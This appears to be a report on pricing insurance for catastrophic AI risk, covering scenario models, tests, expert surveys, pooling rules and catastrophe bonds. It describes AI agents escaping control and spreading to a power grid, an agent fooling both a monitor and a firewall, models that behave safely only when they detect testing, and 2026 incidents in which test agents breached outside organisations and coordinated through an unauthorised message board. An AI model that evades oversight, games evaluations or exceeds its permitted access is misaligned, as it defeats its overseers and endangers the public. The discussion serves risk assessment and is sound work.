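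The maximum probable loss depends heavily on the threshold. Trout and colleagues want modellers to publish AI scenarios with "probable maximum losses" (insurers' term for a similar measure) and with losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. In the four-disaster example, the loss is $10 billion at a threshold of 1 in 250 years, $100 billion at 1 in 1,000, and $1 trillion at the launch threshold applied to a year. A regulator who adopted the 1-in-250 figure would see no need for the layer above $15 billion, although that layer accounts for more than half of the fair premium. Whatever the threshold, a maximum probable loss only sets the policy's limit, and pricing the policy also requires the probability of every loss below that limit.

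### One scenario worked through

Suppose the disaster is a long blackout caused by AI agents that a developer has lost control of. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The developer's agents break into an outside organisation | 0.5 times a year |
| Nobody stops them before they spread to other organisations | 10% of break-ins |
| They reach the computers that run an electricity grid | 4% of the cases in which they spread |
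| They cause a long blackout | 5% of the cases in which they reach the grid |

Multiplying the four gives a 0.01% chance a year. Analysts would then estimate the damage by adding up the costs of deaths, repairs, spoiled goods and lost business for a given region and length of blackout. If the total is $100 billion, the scenario adds $10 million to the fair premium: $0.1 million for the first $1 billion of cover, $1.4 million for the layer from $1 billion to $15 billion, and $8.5 million for the layer from $15 billion to $100 billion.

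Now suppose grid companies use the same software as the organisations already attacked, so the agents reach the grid in 40% of cases instead of 4%. The scenario's fair premium rises tenfold to $100 million. Because the method multiplies the steps, a tenfold mistake in any one of them changes the premium tenfold.

The total premium changes less if the blackout is only one of several scenarios. In the earlier example, a $100 billion disaster had a 0.1% yearly chance from all causes. If the blackout accounted for a tenth of that chance, the tenfold change would raise the fair premium for the top layer from $93.5 million to $170 million, so an error in one number could nearly double the price.

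The percentages in the table are *conditional probabilities*: each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Ignoring that condition can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose AI agents are contained by a monitoring program and a firewall, each of which fails in one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together in one attack in 10,000. But an agent that can fool the monitor may also be good at getting through firewalls. If the firewall fails in half of the attacks that defeat the monitor, both fail together in one attack in 200, 50 times as often. Jackson and colleagues warn that simpler cyber-risk models often omit such links, and they recommend *Bayesian networks*, diagrams that show which probabilities depend on which.

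Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind. Each one multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The chance of success at each step of an attack depends on success in the previous step and on how well AI systems score on tests of hacking skill. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the numbers in one model, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, so the researchers used a language model to simulate the experts for the full set of models.

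On the ransomware model, where both gave estimates, the experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The experts and the language model agreed fairly well about the chance that each step would succeed. The gap came from their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. These quantities have no natural maximum, and public data on them are poor. In two of the nine models, the estimated risk fell with AI, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the language model giving ranges that were too narrow. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which would include setting a premium.

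Some methods estimate likelihood in broad bands instead of exact numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a method that multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it and the chance that the misuse does harm. Assessors place the result in one of several likelihood bands. Bands reflect the uncertainty better, but an insurer has to set a specific premium. With a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fair premium for the top layer could be anywhere from $8.5 million to $85 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the whole field as still in its infancy.

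### Published catastrophe scenarios and their figures

The most detailed published estimate concerns an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplies six quantities: the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could overcome the practical obstacles without being stopped, the number who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic (about 20%) and the resulting deaths (about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million). He based the numbers on past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

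Righetti puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without the AI capabilities he is concerned about. With no new safeguards, he estimates that it would rise to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers produce workable plans. That increase means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. The 1.0% estimate has a range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their middle estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

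These figures are easy to misuse when setting a premium. Righetti's $100 billion is an average annual loss that includes the great majority of years in which nothing happens, while Trout and colleagues use the same figure for the direct damage from one catastrophe. Righetti counts each death at a little over $8 million, so an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost more than $20 trillion, and a policy capped at $100 billion would cover very little of that. The fair premium for the policy's top layer would rise by about $720 million a year (0.85% of $85 billion), and only if courts made AI developers pay. That increase would cover every developer whose model might have helped, since the estimate is for AI as a whole.

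Righetti's central figure is also the median of his simulated results, but a fair premium is based on the average. He puts total expected deaths with AI help at 14,000 a year, within a range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the results follow a lognormal curve, which is common when an estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers, the average is about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths. An insurer who used the median would charge far too little, even if Righetti's estimates were all correct. The figures also differ between versions of the paper. GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion.

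Other published scenarios can help estimate the size of a loss. Lloyd's (2024), the London insurance market, modelled a pandemic with researchers at Cambridge and estimated $13.6 trillion in lost output worldwide over five years. The scenario does not involve AI, but an epidemic would do similar damage if AI had helped design the virus. The estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the $20 trillion implied by Righetti's numbers. This is only weak support, since the Lloyd's figure measures lost output and Righetti's is a value placed on deaths.

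| Estimate | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, attack planning and laboratory help | About $100 billion a year | Extra expected harm, averaged over all years |
| Righetti, if AI also helps find new viruses | About 50,000 deaths a year, against 2,000 without AI help | Expected deaths, averaged over all years |
| Trout and colleagues, AI catastrophe | About $100 billion, plus several trillion in lost output | One event |
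| Lloyd's, pandemic without AI | $13.6 trillion, from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion | Output lost over five years after one event |

Insurers' own lists are less precise. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members' opinions in 2025 because credible claims data did not exist (*Understanding AI Exposures*, 2026). The report's scenarios include an AI-controlled water system that contaminates drinking water and an AI-controlled drone that terrorists use as a weapon. Members rated possible losses in words such as "minimal" and "low", assuming that the policy covered them. An insurer can use these ratings to decide which policies to check first, but nobody can calculate a fair premium from them.

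### Using tests to set a price

An AI system has one advantage over a hurricane, which is that an insurer can test it thousands of times before selling the policy. Trout and colleagues use such tests to fill in their expected-loss calculation, which forms the core of a longer pricing formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

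- *Severity* is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from past AI incidents, from the cost of similar mistakes by people and from *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do harm.
- *Probability*, again per use, would come from evaluations that imitate normal work and count the failures.
- *Exposure* is usage, for example the number of tasks in a year.
- *System specification* adjusts the price for features such as how freely the agent can act and which safeguards it has.
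- *Sector* reflects the fact that the same mistake costs more in a bank than in a stockroom.
- *Accumulation loading* is a charge for the possibility that one fault will hurt many customers at once.
- The division by one minus the *profit margin* leaves the insurer that share of the premium as profit.

If a bank's AI agents carry out 20 million tasks a year, one task in a million goes wrong, and each failure costs $50,000, the expected annual loss is $1 million. An insurer might multiply this by 0.9 for good safeguards and by 1.5 for the risks of banking, which gives $1.35 million. That is the actuarially fair premium if both adjustments are accurate. An accumulation loading of 1.2 and a profit margin of 10% bring the market premium to $1.8 million.

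Testing could work well for common failures, and its estimates can be much more up to date than a claims record. For a catastrophe, a clean test record has the same limitation as the four quiet years. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3 failures in 10,000 tasks, or up to 6,000 serious failures a year across the bank's 20 million tasks. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a billion tasks, testers would need about three billion tasks without one.

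Tests are more useful for estimating the individual steps of a causal model. In the blackout scenario, a developer could simulate 1,000 break-ins and count how often its security team failed to stop the agents in time. If the team failed 100 times, the estimate for that step would be 10%, plus or minus about two percentage points. This would be much better than a guess if the simulation resembled a real attack.

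Red teaming gives weaker evidence about severity than Trout and colleagues suggest when they write that it bounds the upper end of possible losses. The worst result that testers produce in a few weeks shows only that things can get at least that bad. A criminal with more time, or with a better method discovered next year, may cause more harm. A red team's failure to cause a disaster should lower the estimate somewhat, and by more if the team was skilled and had full access to the system, but it does not justify an upper limit on the loss.

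In biology, the measurements are uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports from a meeting of experts that testing lags behind what the models can do. It is hard to measure how much a model helps in a laboratory, partly because much laboratory skill is never written down. This uncertainty affects Righetti's estimate, which depends on the share of graduates who could make a virus with AI help.

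A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Carpenter and colleagues point out that even open-ended tests may miss capabilities that a system conceals. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one real task out of 1,000, but detects nine tests out of ten and behaves safely in those. The testers will measure one failure in 10,000, and the premium will be a tenth of what it should be. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong number. The insurer would do better to make tests harder to distinguish from real work and compare the results with records of the model's behaviour in customer use.

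### What the 2026 break-ins add

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real organisations. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes the largest case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be kept apart, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

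For the blackout scenario, these incidents are most relevant to how often agents break into an outside organisation. The table's assumed rate was 0.5 break-ins a year for each developer. The two disclosures together involve four organisations and two developers, or about two break-ins per developer if they represent a full year. Using that rate would quadruple the scenario's probability to 0.04% and its fair premium to $40 million.

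An underwriter should hesitate before doing so. Three of the four breaches had a similar cause, so they may count as one event. The developers will presumably set up later tests more carefully, which should reduce the rate. But these are only the breaches that somebody noticed and disclosed. The number of test runs also matters, since four breaches in a hundred runs would be far more worrying than four in ten million.

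The incidents reveal much less about the later steps. If each break-in had an independent chance of growing into a catastrophe, four break-ins without one would only rule out a chance above 53% at the 95% confidence level. We therefore can't tell from the incidents whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. At two break-ins a year, the fair premium for the top layer would be $170 million if the chance were 1 in 1,000 and $1.7 million if it were 1 in 100,000.

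They are better evidence about whether agents fail independently. If each of the 1,200 agents had decided separately, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, about one would have joined. A risk model that treated the agents as independent would have put the chance of 700 joining at practically zero. Insurers should assume that copies of the same AI model will often fail together, especially when they can communicate.

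Near misses can improve pricing only if developers report them, and a developer that expects each report to raise its premium has a reason not to. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a similar problem in cyber insurance, where lawyers sometimes prefer not to record what went wrong in case a court sees it. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and an anonymous reporting system for other incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Developers might file anonymous reports because insurers could not use them to raise the responsible developer's premium, and the reports would help insurers estimate how often near misses happen across the industry.

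### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

Murray and colleagues warn that cyber data more than a year old may no longer describe the threat. Their own work is an example of how much AI can change in less than a year. To represent the best AI available in autumn 2025, they used a model that could complete 55% of the tasks in one hacking test. Trout and colleagues report that by April 2026 Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

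Better AI also helps defenders. Mozilla used the same model to fix 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser that April, compared with 258 in the whole of 2025. An old estimate may therefore be too high for some attacks and too low for others, so an insurer can't correct it by raising every premium by the same percentage each year.

According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Nobody has shown that the risk of catastrophe grows at the same pace, but if it did, the average risk over a one-year policy would be 3.4 times the risk on the day the policy began. A premium based on the first day's risk would then cover less than a third of the expected payout. For a three-month policy, it would cover about three quarters.

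## Getting a price from experts and investors

Tests and scenarios leave some questions to judgement, such as how likely a runaway agent is to get from an office network into the controls of a power grid. A regulator can ask experts or look at what investors charge to bear the risk.

### Asking experts

*Structured expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for turning expert opinions into a probability. The organisers define the event precisely, give every expert the same evidence (including the latest test results) and ask each one privately for a best estimate and a range. The experts then compare their reasons and may revise their answers, and the organisers combine the answers into one probability.

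Many versions include *calibration questions*, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. If an expert gives 90% ranges, the truth should fall inside them nine times in ten. A method that Roger Cooke published in 1991 gives more weight in the final answer to experts who pass this test with usefully narrow ranges.

There are good calibration questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding prediction records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's predictions of the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The three groups' median answers were all between 3 and 3.5 hours, so the result will give little indication of which group is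 more accurate. A question about when AI will manage eight-hour tasks is better for comparing them, because superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

Skill at such questions may not carry over to estimating very small probabilities, which are also much harder to check. Suppose an expert puts a 1% chance on each of many unrelated disasters. If none of them happened, a statistician would still need about 300 such forecasts to reject her estimate at the usual 5% level. A regulator can use calibration tests to identify an overconfident expert, but not to decide whether 1% or 0.01% is the better estimate for a catastrophe.

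### How the pooling rule sets the price

Suppose two equally trusted experts estimate the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the insurer $100 billion. One says 0.01%, which implies a fair premium of $10 million, and the other says 1%, which implies $1 billion. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is 0.505%, which gives a premium of $505 million. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%, which gives a premium of $100 million.

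Forecasters often prefer to convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean of the odds and convert the result back to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this logarithmic pooling. For probabilities this small, the conversion to odds changes the premium by less than half a million dollars. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used a geometric mean to combine its members' estimates of the chance of a third world war. Estimates of 10%, 10%, 12% and 40% gave a result of 15%, where an arithmetic mean would have given 18%. The choice of mean matters much more when experts disagree by a factor of 100.

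*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. The table applies its results to the two experts.

| Rule | When it is correct | Pooled chance | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | One expert has the right model, with equal chances for each | 0.505% | $505 million |
| Geometric mean of the odds | Among other cases, both started from even odds, saw independent evidence and made it out to be twice as strong as it was | 0.1% | $100 million |
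| Multiplied odds, shared starting estimate of 1% | Each expert has independent evidence | 0.01% | $10 million |
| Multiplied odds, shared starting estimate of 0.01% | Each expert has independent evidence | 1% | $1 billion |

In the last two rows, the figure the regulator should adopt depends on where the experts started. If both started at 1%, the one who still says 1% has learned nothing, while the other has found strong evidence of safety, so the regulator should adopt the lower figure. If both started at 0.01%, the same argument favours 1%. The regulator therefore needs to ask the experts where they started and what changed their minds, as well as what they now believe.

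For an expected loss, the arithmetic mean is usually the right default. AI experts mostly disagree about which picture of the technology is correct, and they share much of their evidence. Suppose an insurer charges $100 million a year. If the optimist is right, the insurer gains an average of $90 million a year, and if the pessimist is right, it loses an average of $900 million. If each is equally likely to be right, its expected loss is $405 million a year. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) makes the general point that the choice of pooling rule should depend on context, especially the penalty for error. Geometric pooling suits a contest that scores forecasts by their logarithms, but an insurer's losses are in dollars.

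If the price is based on the arithmetic mean of experts' estimates, one expert with a high estimate can largely determine it. If nine experts put the probability at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 1%, the arithmetic mean gives a price of $109 million, of which $100 million comes from the tenth expert. The geometric mean gives $16 million. A regulator that distrusts the tenth expert should still use the arithmetic mean but give her less weight, for a reason it can state, because the geometric mean would reduce the influence of every high estimate, including any that turn out to be right.

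### What forecasters now say

Published estimates differ by about as much as the two invented ones. In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. When the institute told them to assume rapid progress in AI, both groups' estimates roughly doubled.

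Some prominent researchers are far more worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times).

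To compare these figures with the earlier examples, the next table spreads each one evenly over its period and applies it to the layer from $15 billion to $100 billion.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Fair premium for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, to 2030 | 0.02% | $19 million |
| Median expert, to 2030 | 0.07% | $57 million |
| Hubinger, over ten years | More than 1% | More than $890 million |

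These premiums cover the whole industry, not one developer. They are also probably too low for the layer, even if the forecasts are right, because a disaster could do $100 billion of damage without killing close to 10% of humanity. An underwriter would prefer the panel's answers about smaller events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also covers a smaller AI harm event and financial losses from cybercrime.

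The panel's figures are medians, which ignore how high the highest estimates go. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had published at six leading venues estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. If those were chances of an insured loss, a premium based on the mean would be nearly twice one based on the median. The question gave no time frame, so nobody can turn the answers into a yearly rate. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied. They did so in December 2024, though the results came out in September 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

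Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to all such numbers, saying in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her objection is strongest against estimates of extinction. A panel that also forecasts break-ins and cybercrime losses can build a record that others can judge it by, even if that record is weak evidence of how well it forecasts the very worst events.

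### A compulsory survey that sets the fee

Trout proposes basing a public scheme, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, on such a survey. Every developer that trains a model above a set level of *effective compute* would have to join. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the training methods are. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the disasters that private insurers can't.

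A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be. To estimate how likely each one is, it would survey independent experts and developers every year. In Trout's sample question, respondents estimate the likelihood of disaster D within time t from an AI trained on compute x. The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey, and a developer that had skipped the last survey would not be allowed to train a new frontier model. The survey would include developers because they know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and they could reveal what this knowledge implies about risk without giving away the details.

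Trout criticises the American nuclear scheme for basing fees on a reactor's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to be more careful once they had built it. His sample survey question has the same weakness. If the experts know only how much compute a model used, a developer can lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by improving the safeguards on a large one. He mentions individualised fees, which would require survey questions about each developer's safeguards. A yearly fee scale would also go out of date as quickly as the premium for a one-year policy.

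### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The agency can't wait for a catastrophe to find out who answered well. Trout would pay respondents by the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each person gives an opinion and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The total, in the form given by *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), is a prediction score plus α times an information score:

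Score = Σ xₖ ln(yₖ ÷ xₖ) + α ln(xⱼ ÷ gⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of people who choose answer k, and yₖ is the share that the respondent predicted. Her answer is j, and gⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. The first part of the formula is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The second part rewards answers that are more popular than people predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), an answer that half the group chooses scores well if the group predicted 25% and badly if it predicted 75%.

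Suppose 100 experts must say whether the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is closer to 1% or to 0.01%. Thirty choose 1%, and each predicts that 30% of the panel will do so. The other seventy choose 0.01%, and each predicts that only 15% will choose 1%.

| | Chose 1% | Chose 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 30% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of the predictions | 18.47% | 80.19% |
| Information score | 0.49 | −0.14 |
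| Prediction score | 0 | −0.07 |
| Total, with α = 1 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

The rule works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the figure is 1% expects 30% of the panel to agree, so she expects an information score of 0.49 for answering 1% and −0.14 for answering 0.01%. An expert who believes it is 0.01% expects only 15% of the panel to choose 1%, so he expects a score of about 0.03 for answering 0.01% and about −0.10 for answering 1%. Each therefore expects to do best by answering honestly, provided the others do too.

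The scoring encourages honest answers but doesn't determine how to pool them. In this example, the arithmetic mean gives a fee of $307 million and the geometric mean gives $40 million. Trout doesn't specify a pooling rule, though the choice would change the fee more than most of the dishonest answers the scoring is meant to prevent.

### Whether the serum would survive developers

A developer has an incentive to give a low answer. On the panel of 100, one developer that switches from 1% to 0.01% lowers the fee by $9.9 million and loses 0.62 points, so each point would have to be worth about $16 million to remove the incentive to switch. Trout suggests scaling up the payments dramatically. If the whole panel were paid at that rate, each of the seventy experts who chose 0.01% would owe $3.3 million. Giving every panel member a flat payment large enough to cover that loss would cost more than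 $330 million, which exceeds the fee itself. Applying the rate only to developers would cost less.

He also suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. This adds no expense and removes the developer's reason to understate its own risk. But its answers would still affect its rivals' fees, which it would like to be high. Trout relies on this rivalry to break up collusion, but it also gives each developer a motive to exaggerate the risk. His proposal that independent experts make up the vast majority of the panel is better protection. Even if five developers on a panel of 100 all switched their estimates from 1% to 0.01%, the fee would fall by only about $50 million.

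Collusion among the whole panel is harder to deter through the score. If everyone agreed to answer 0.01% and predicted that everyone would, each person would score zero. With α = 1, honest answers would also give the panel a total score of zero, so the group would lose nothing by lying. Trout proposes fining colluders heavily and rewarding whistleblowers. He would also ban participants from polling experts just before the survey, because predictions need to come from private knowledge.

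That ban would not cover surveys by other people. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes, following Prelec, that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when everyone knows how opinion is distributed. Several distributions of opinion on AI catastrophe are already public, and the programme's own results would add another each year. The agency could keep its results secret, but developers would then find it harder to see which risks they had to reduce. The same paper points out that the score is minus infinity if someone predicts that nobody will choose an answer and somebody does. The agency would therefore have to set a minimum prediction, such as 1%.

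The serum does have an advantage on questions about catastrophes, because it pays experts straight away. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, observes that experts who are paid for accuracy only after the deadline do best to answer as if a global catastrophe won't happen, since the money would be no use to them if it did. However, the serum pays experts for holding a surprisingly common opinion, and if the whole panel shares a mistaken assumption, honest answers will still produce the wrong premium.

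Experimental evidence is limited. Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind and concludes that the evidence does not yet support using them in policy. Most experiments meant to test the serum told participants that honesty would earn them the most but did not explain the scoring, so they tested only the effect of that assurance. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It often works. In one experiment, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings but gave 44% when the money was real, while others who had received the assurance said 47%. In another study, the assurance reduced the gap between hypothetical and real votes on a donation, but only among women and inexperienced participants. An AI company would have its lawyers study the formula, so an assurance alone would probably have little effect.

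One experiment left out the assurance and showed people only their scores. They still became more honest about which names they recognised on a list that included made-up ones, though nobody in that study had millions of dollars at stake. In a test of a related method, players in a repeated game soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, and a fixed payment produced more honest answers than the method did.

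Even professional survey organisers can make mistakes with questions about other people's answers. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error involving such a question, which the institute later corrected.

*Reciprocal scoring*, which is easier to explain, pays each group of people for getting close to another group's median answer. In a trial with 1,284 people, those asked to predict superforecasters' answers did significantly better than people with no incentive, and about as well as people whose pay depended on the actual outcomes. Experts might still hold back private knowledge that they didn't expect the other group to have. On this evidence, an agency could pay for accuracy on short-term questions, use reciprocal scoring for catastrophes, and give developers' answers no direct weight in the fee. Developers could still supply evidence for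 the other experts to judge.

### What a catastrophe bond could reveal

Investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they underestimate the risk. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed using this incentive in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026). A developer would set up a separate company to sell *catastrophe bonds* and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly premium, and if a defined disaster happened, some or all of their money would go towards the damages. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026), a paper on German windstorms, explains that some bonds also have an *exhaustion point*, the level of loss at which investors lose everything.

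Reti and Weil would adjust each developer's payments with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. They discuss three kinds of trigger for the payout:

- A court's award of damages would be accurate but slow.
- A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but it might not match the harm.
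- A threshold for losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's reason to take care.

They suggest that a measurable event could move the money into escrow and a court could release it later. The trigger also determines what the price measures. If the payout depends on court awards, gaps in liability law would lower the price, as they do for liability insurance.

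To work back from the bond's price to a probability, begin with the *spread*, the interest that investors receive above the return on the safe assets. It covers the expected loss and a loading. If the loading is m times the expected loss, then:

Expected loss = spread ÷ (1 + m)

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money a year and a loading of four to six times that, so the developer would pay 10–14% a year. Conversely, a 12% spread implies an expected loss of 2.4% if the loading is four times the expected loss, and 1.7% if it is six times. The bond market usually quotes the whole spread as a multiple of the expected loss. On that measure, Reti and Weil assume a multiple of five to seven, and they report two to five for past bonds. At a multiple of two, the same 12% spread would imply an expected loss of 6%. An analyst who assumes the wrong multiple will get the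 probability wrong by the same factor.

By one estimate, five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350–500 million of cover. That would pay for little of the damage from a $100 billion disaster, but a small bond could still help price a large layer of cover. If a $500 million bond lost all its value once damage passed $15 billion, its expected loss would equal the chance of passing that point, 0.11% in the four-disaster example. Adding a loading of five times the expected loss would bring the spread to only 0.66%. Investors might refuse to tie up their money for so little. If they wanted at least 2% whatever the risk, dividing the spread by six to recover the expected loss would give 0.33%, three times the true chance.

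Trout and colleagues doubted in July 2026 that the price would reveal much. The bonds are complicated, and AI companies know far more about their own systems than investors do. Someone would still have to assess the risk before a bond could be sold, so in their view bonds cannot replace safety standards, underwriting and audits. They also report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. (Weil is one of the report's many contributors, though it states that being listed does not imply agreement with all of it.)

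Reti and Weil would require developers to publish risk measurements and submit to outside audits, which partly answers the objection. But if investors rely on the same audits as the regulator, the bond price mostly reflects what the regulator already knows. If spreads only follow the index and never move before it, the market adds very little information.

Reti and Weil also argue that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors couldn't judge the risk, or that they didn't want an investment that would lose its value just as their technology shares fell. Changes in the spread may be more useful than its level. If the spread rises from 12% to 18% while spreads on hurricane bonds stay the same, investors have probably become more worried about AI or less confident that they understand it.

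### Combining the sources and revising the rate

A regulator could average the probabilities from its scenarios, its expert panel and the bond market, using weights it publishes in advance. Suppose the scenarios give 0.1% for a $100 billion disaster, the panel gives 0.307% and a bond implies 0.2%. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, the average is about 0.2%, and that disaster adds $172 million to the fair premium for the top layer. Averaging is safer than multiplying odds because the sources overlap, since the experts have seen the test results and the investors have read the experts' views. The bond should have little or no weight until it has traded for a while and passed the check against the index.

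The rate will then need revising, but a year without a catastrophe is little reason to lower it. If the two experts who said 0.01% and 1% start with equal weights, one such year reduces the pessimist's weight under Bayes' rule only from 50% to 49.75%, and the $505 million premium falls by about $2.5 million. A catastrophe would raise the premium to about $990 million.

The regulator can learn faster by asking the experts, at the start, about events that should happen sooner if the pessimist is right. Suppose the pessimist sees a 50% chance that AI agents will break into a grid operator's network within a year, and the optimist sees 10%. If it happens, the pessimist's weight rises to 83% and the premium to $835 million. If the year passes without a break-in, the weight falls to 36% and the premium to $364 million. (Both figures assume that neither expert changes the original estimate of the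 catastrophe itself.)

The revision rule could be to recalculate the rate every three months and immediately after any event on the list, and to change it whenever the new figure differs from the current one by more than 25%. The regulator should publish the list, the experts' forecasts and the threshold before the policy starts, so that a developer can't argue after a break-in that it shouldn't count.

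## Charging for harm the policy does not cover

Even when the probabilities are accurate, an actuarially fair premium equals only what the insurer expects to pay. Harm beyond that is an *external cost*, which falls on other people instead of the developer. In the four-disaster example, expected harm is $270 million a year and the fair premium for $100 billion of cover is $180 million, so nobody is charged for the remaining $90 million a year.

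That gap can change what a developer does. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million a year and halves the probability of every disaster, preventing $135 million of expected harm a year. The measure is worth having, but the developer compares the cost only with the saving on its own bill.

| What the developer pays for | Bill without the measure | Bill with it | Saving | Does it adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
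| Fair premium up to $15bn, with the state giving the top layer free | $86m | $43m | $43m | No |
| Fair premium for all $100bn of cover | $180m | $90m | $90m | No |
| Full-cost premium | $270m | $135m | $135m | Yes |

(The developer would also lose its own assets in the $1 trillion disaster. But if it could raise $10 billion, halving that risk is worth only another $0.5 million a year to it.)

A fair premium can also direct safety spending to the wrong place. Two other measures might each cost $30 million a year. Better monitoring would halve the chance of the $1 billion and $10 billion disasters, preventing $35 million of expected harm. Better containment would halve only the chance of the $1 trillion disaster, preventing $50 million. The fair premium falls by the full $35 million for monitoring but by only $5 million for containment, because the insurer never pays more than $100 billion.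 The developer therefore buys monitoring but not containment, even though containment prevents more harm.

The $90 million charge for uncovered harm should go to the government, since the insurer takes on no extra risk in return. Nobody has to set aside capital for that harm, so the developer avoids the $54 billion a year that private cover for the last $900 billion would add.

### What a fair premium leaves out

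In the example, the whole gap comes from the policy limit and equals a third of the expected harm. The real share may be larger. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. If he is right, a fair premium reflects less than half of the expected harm.

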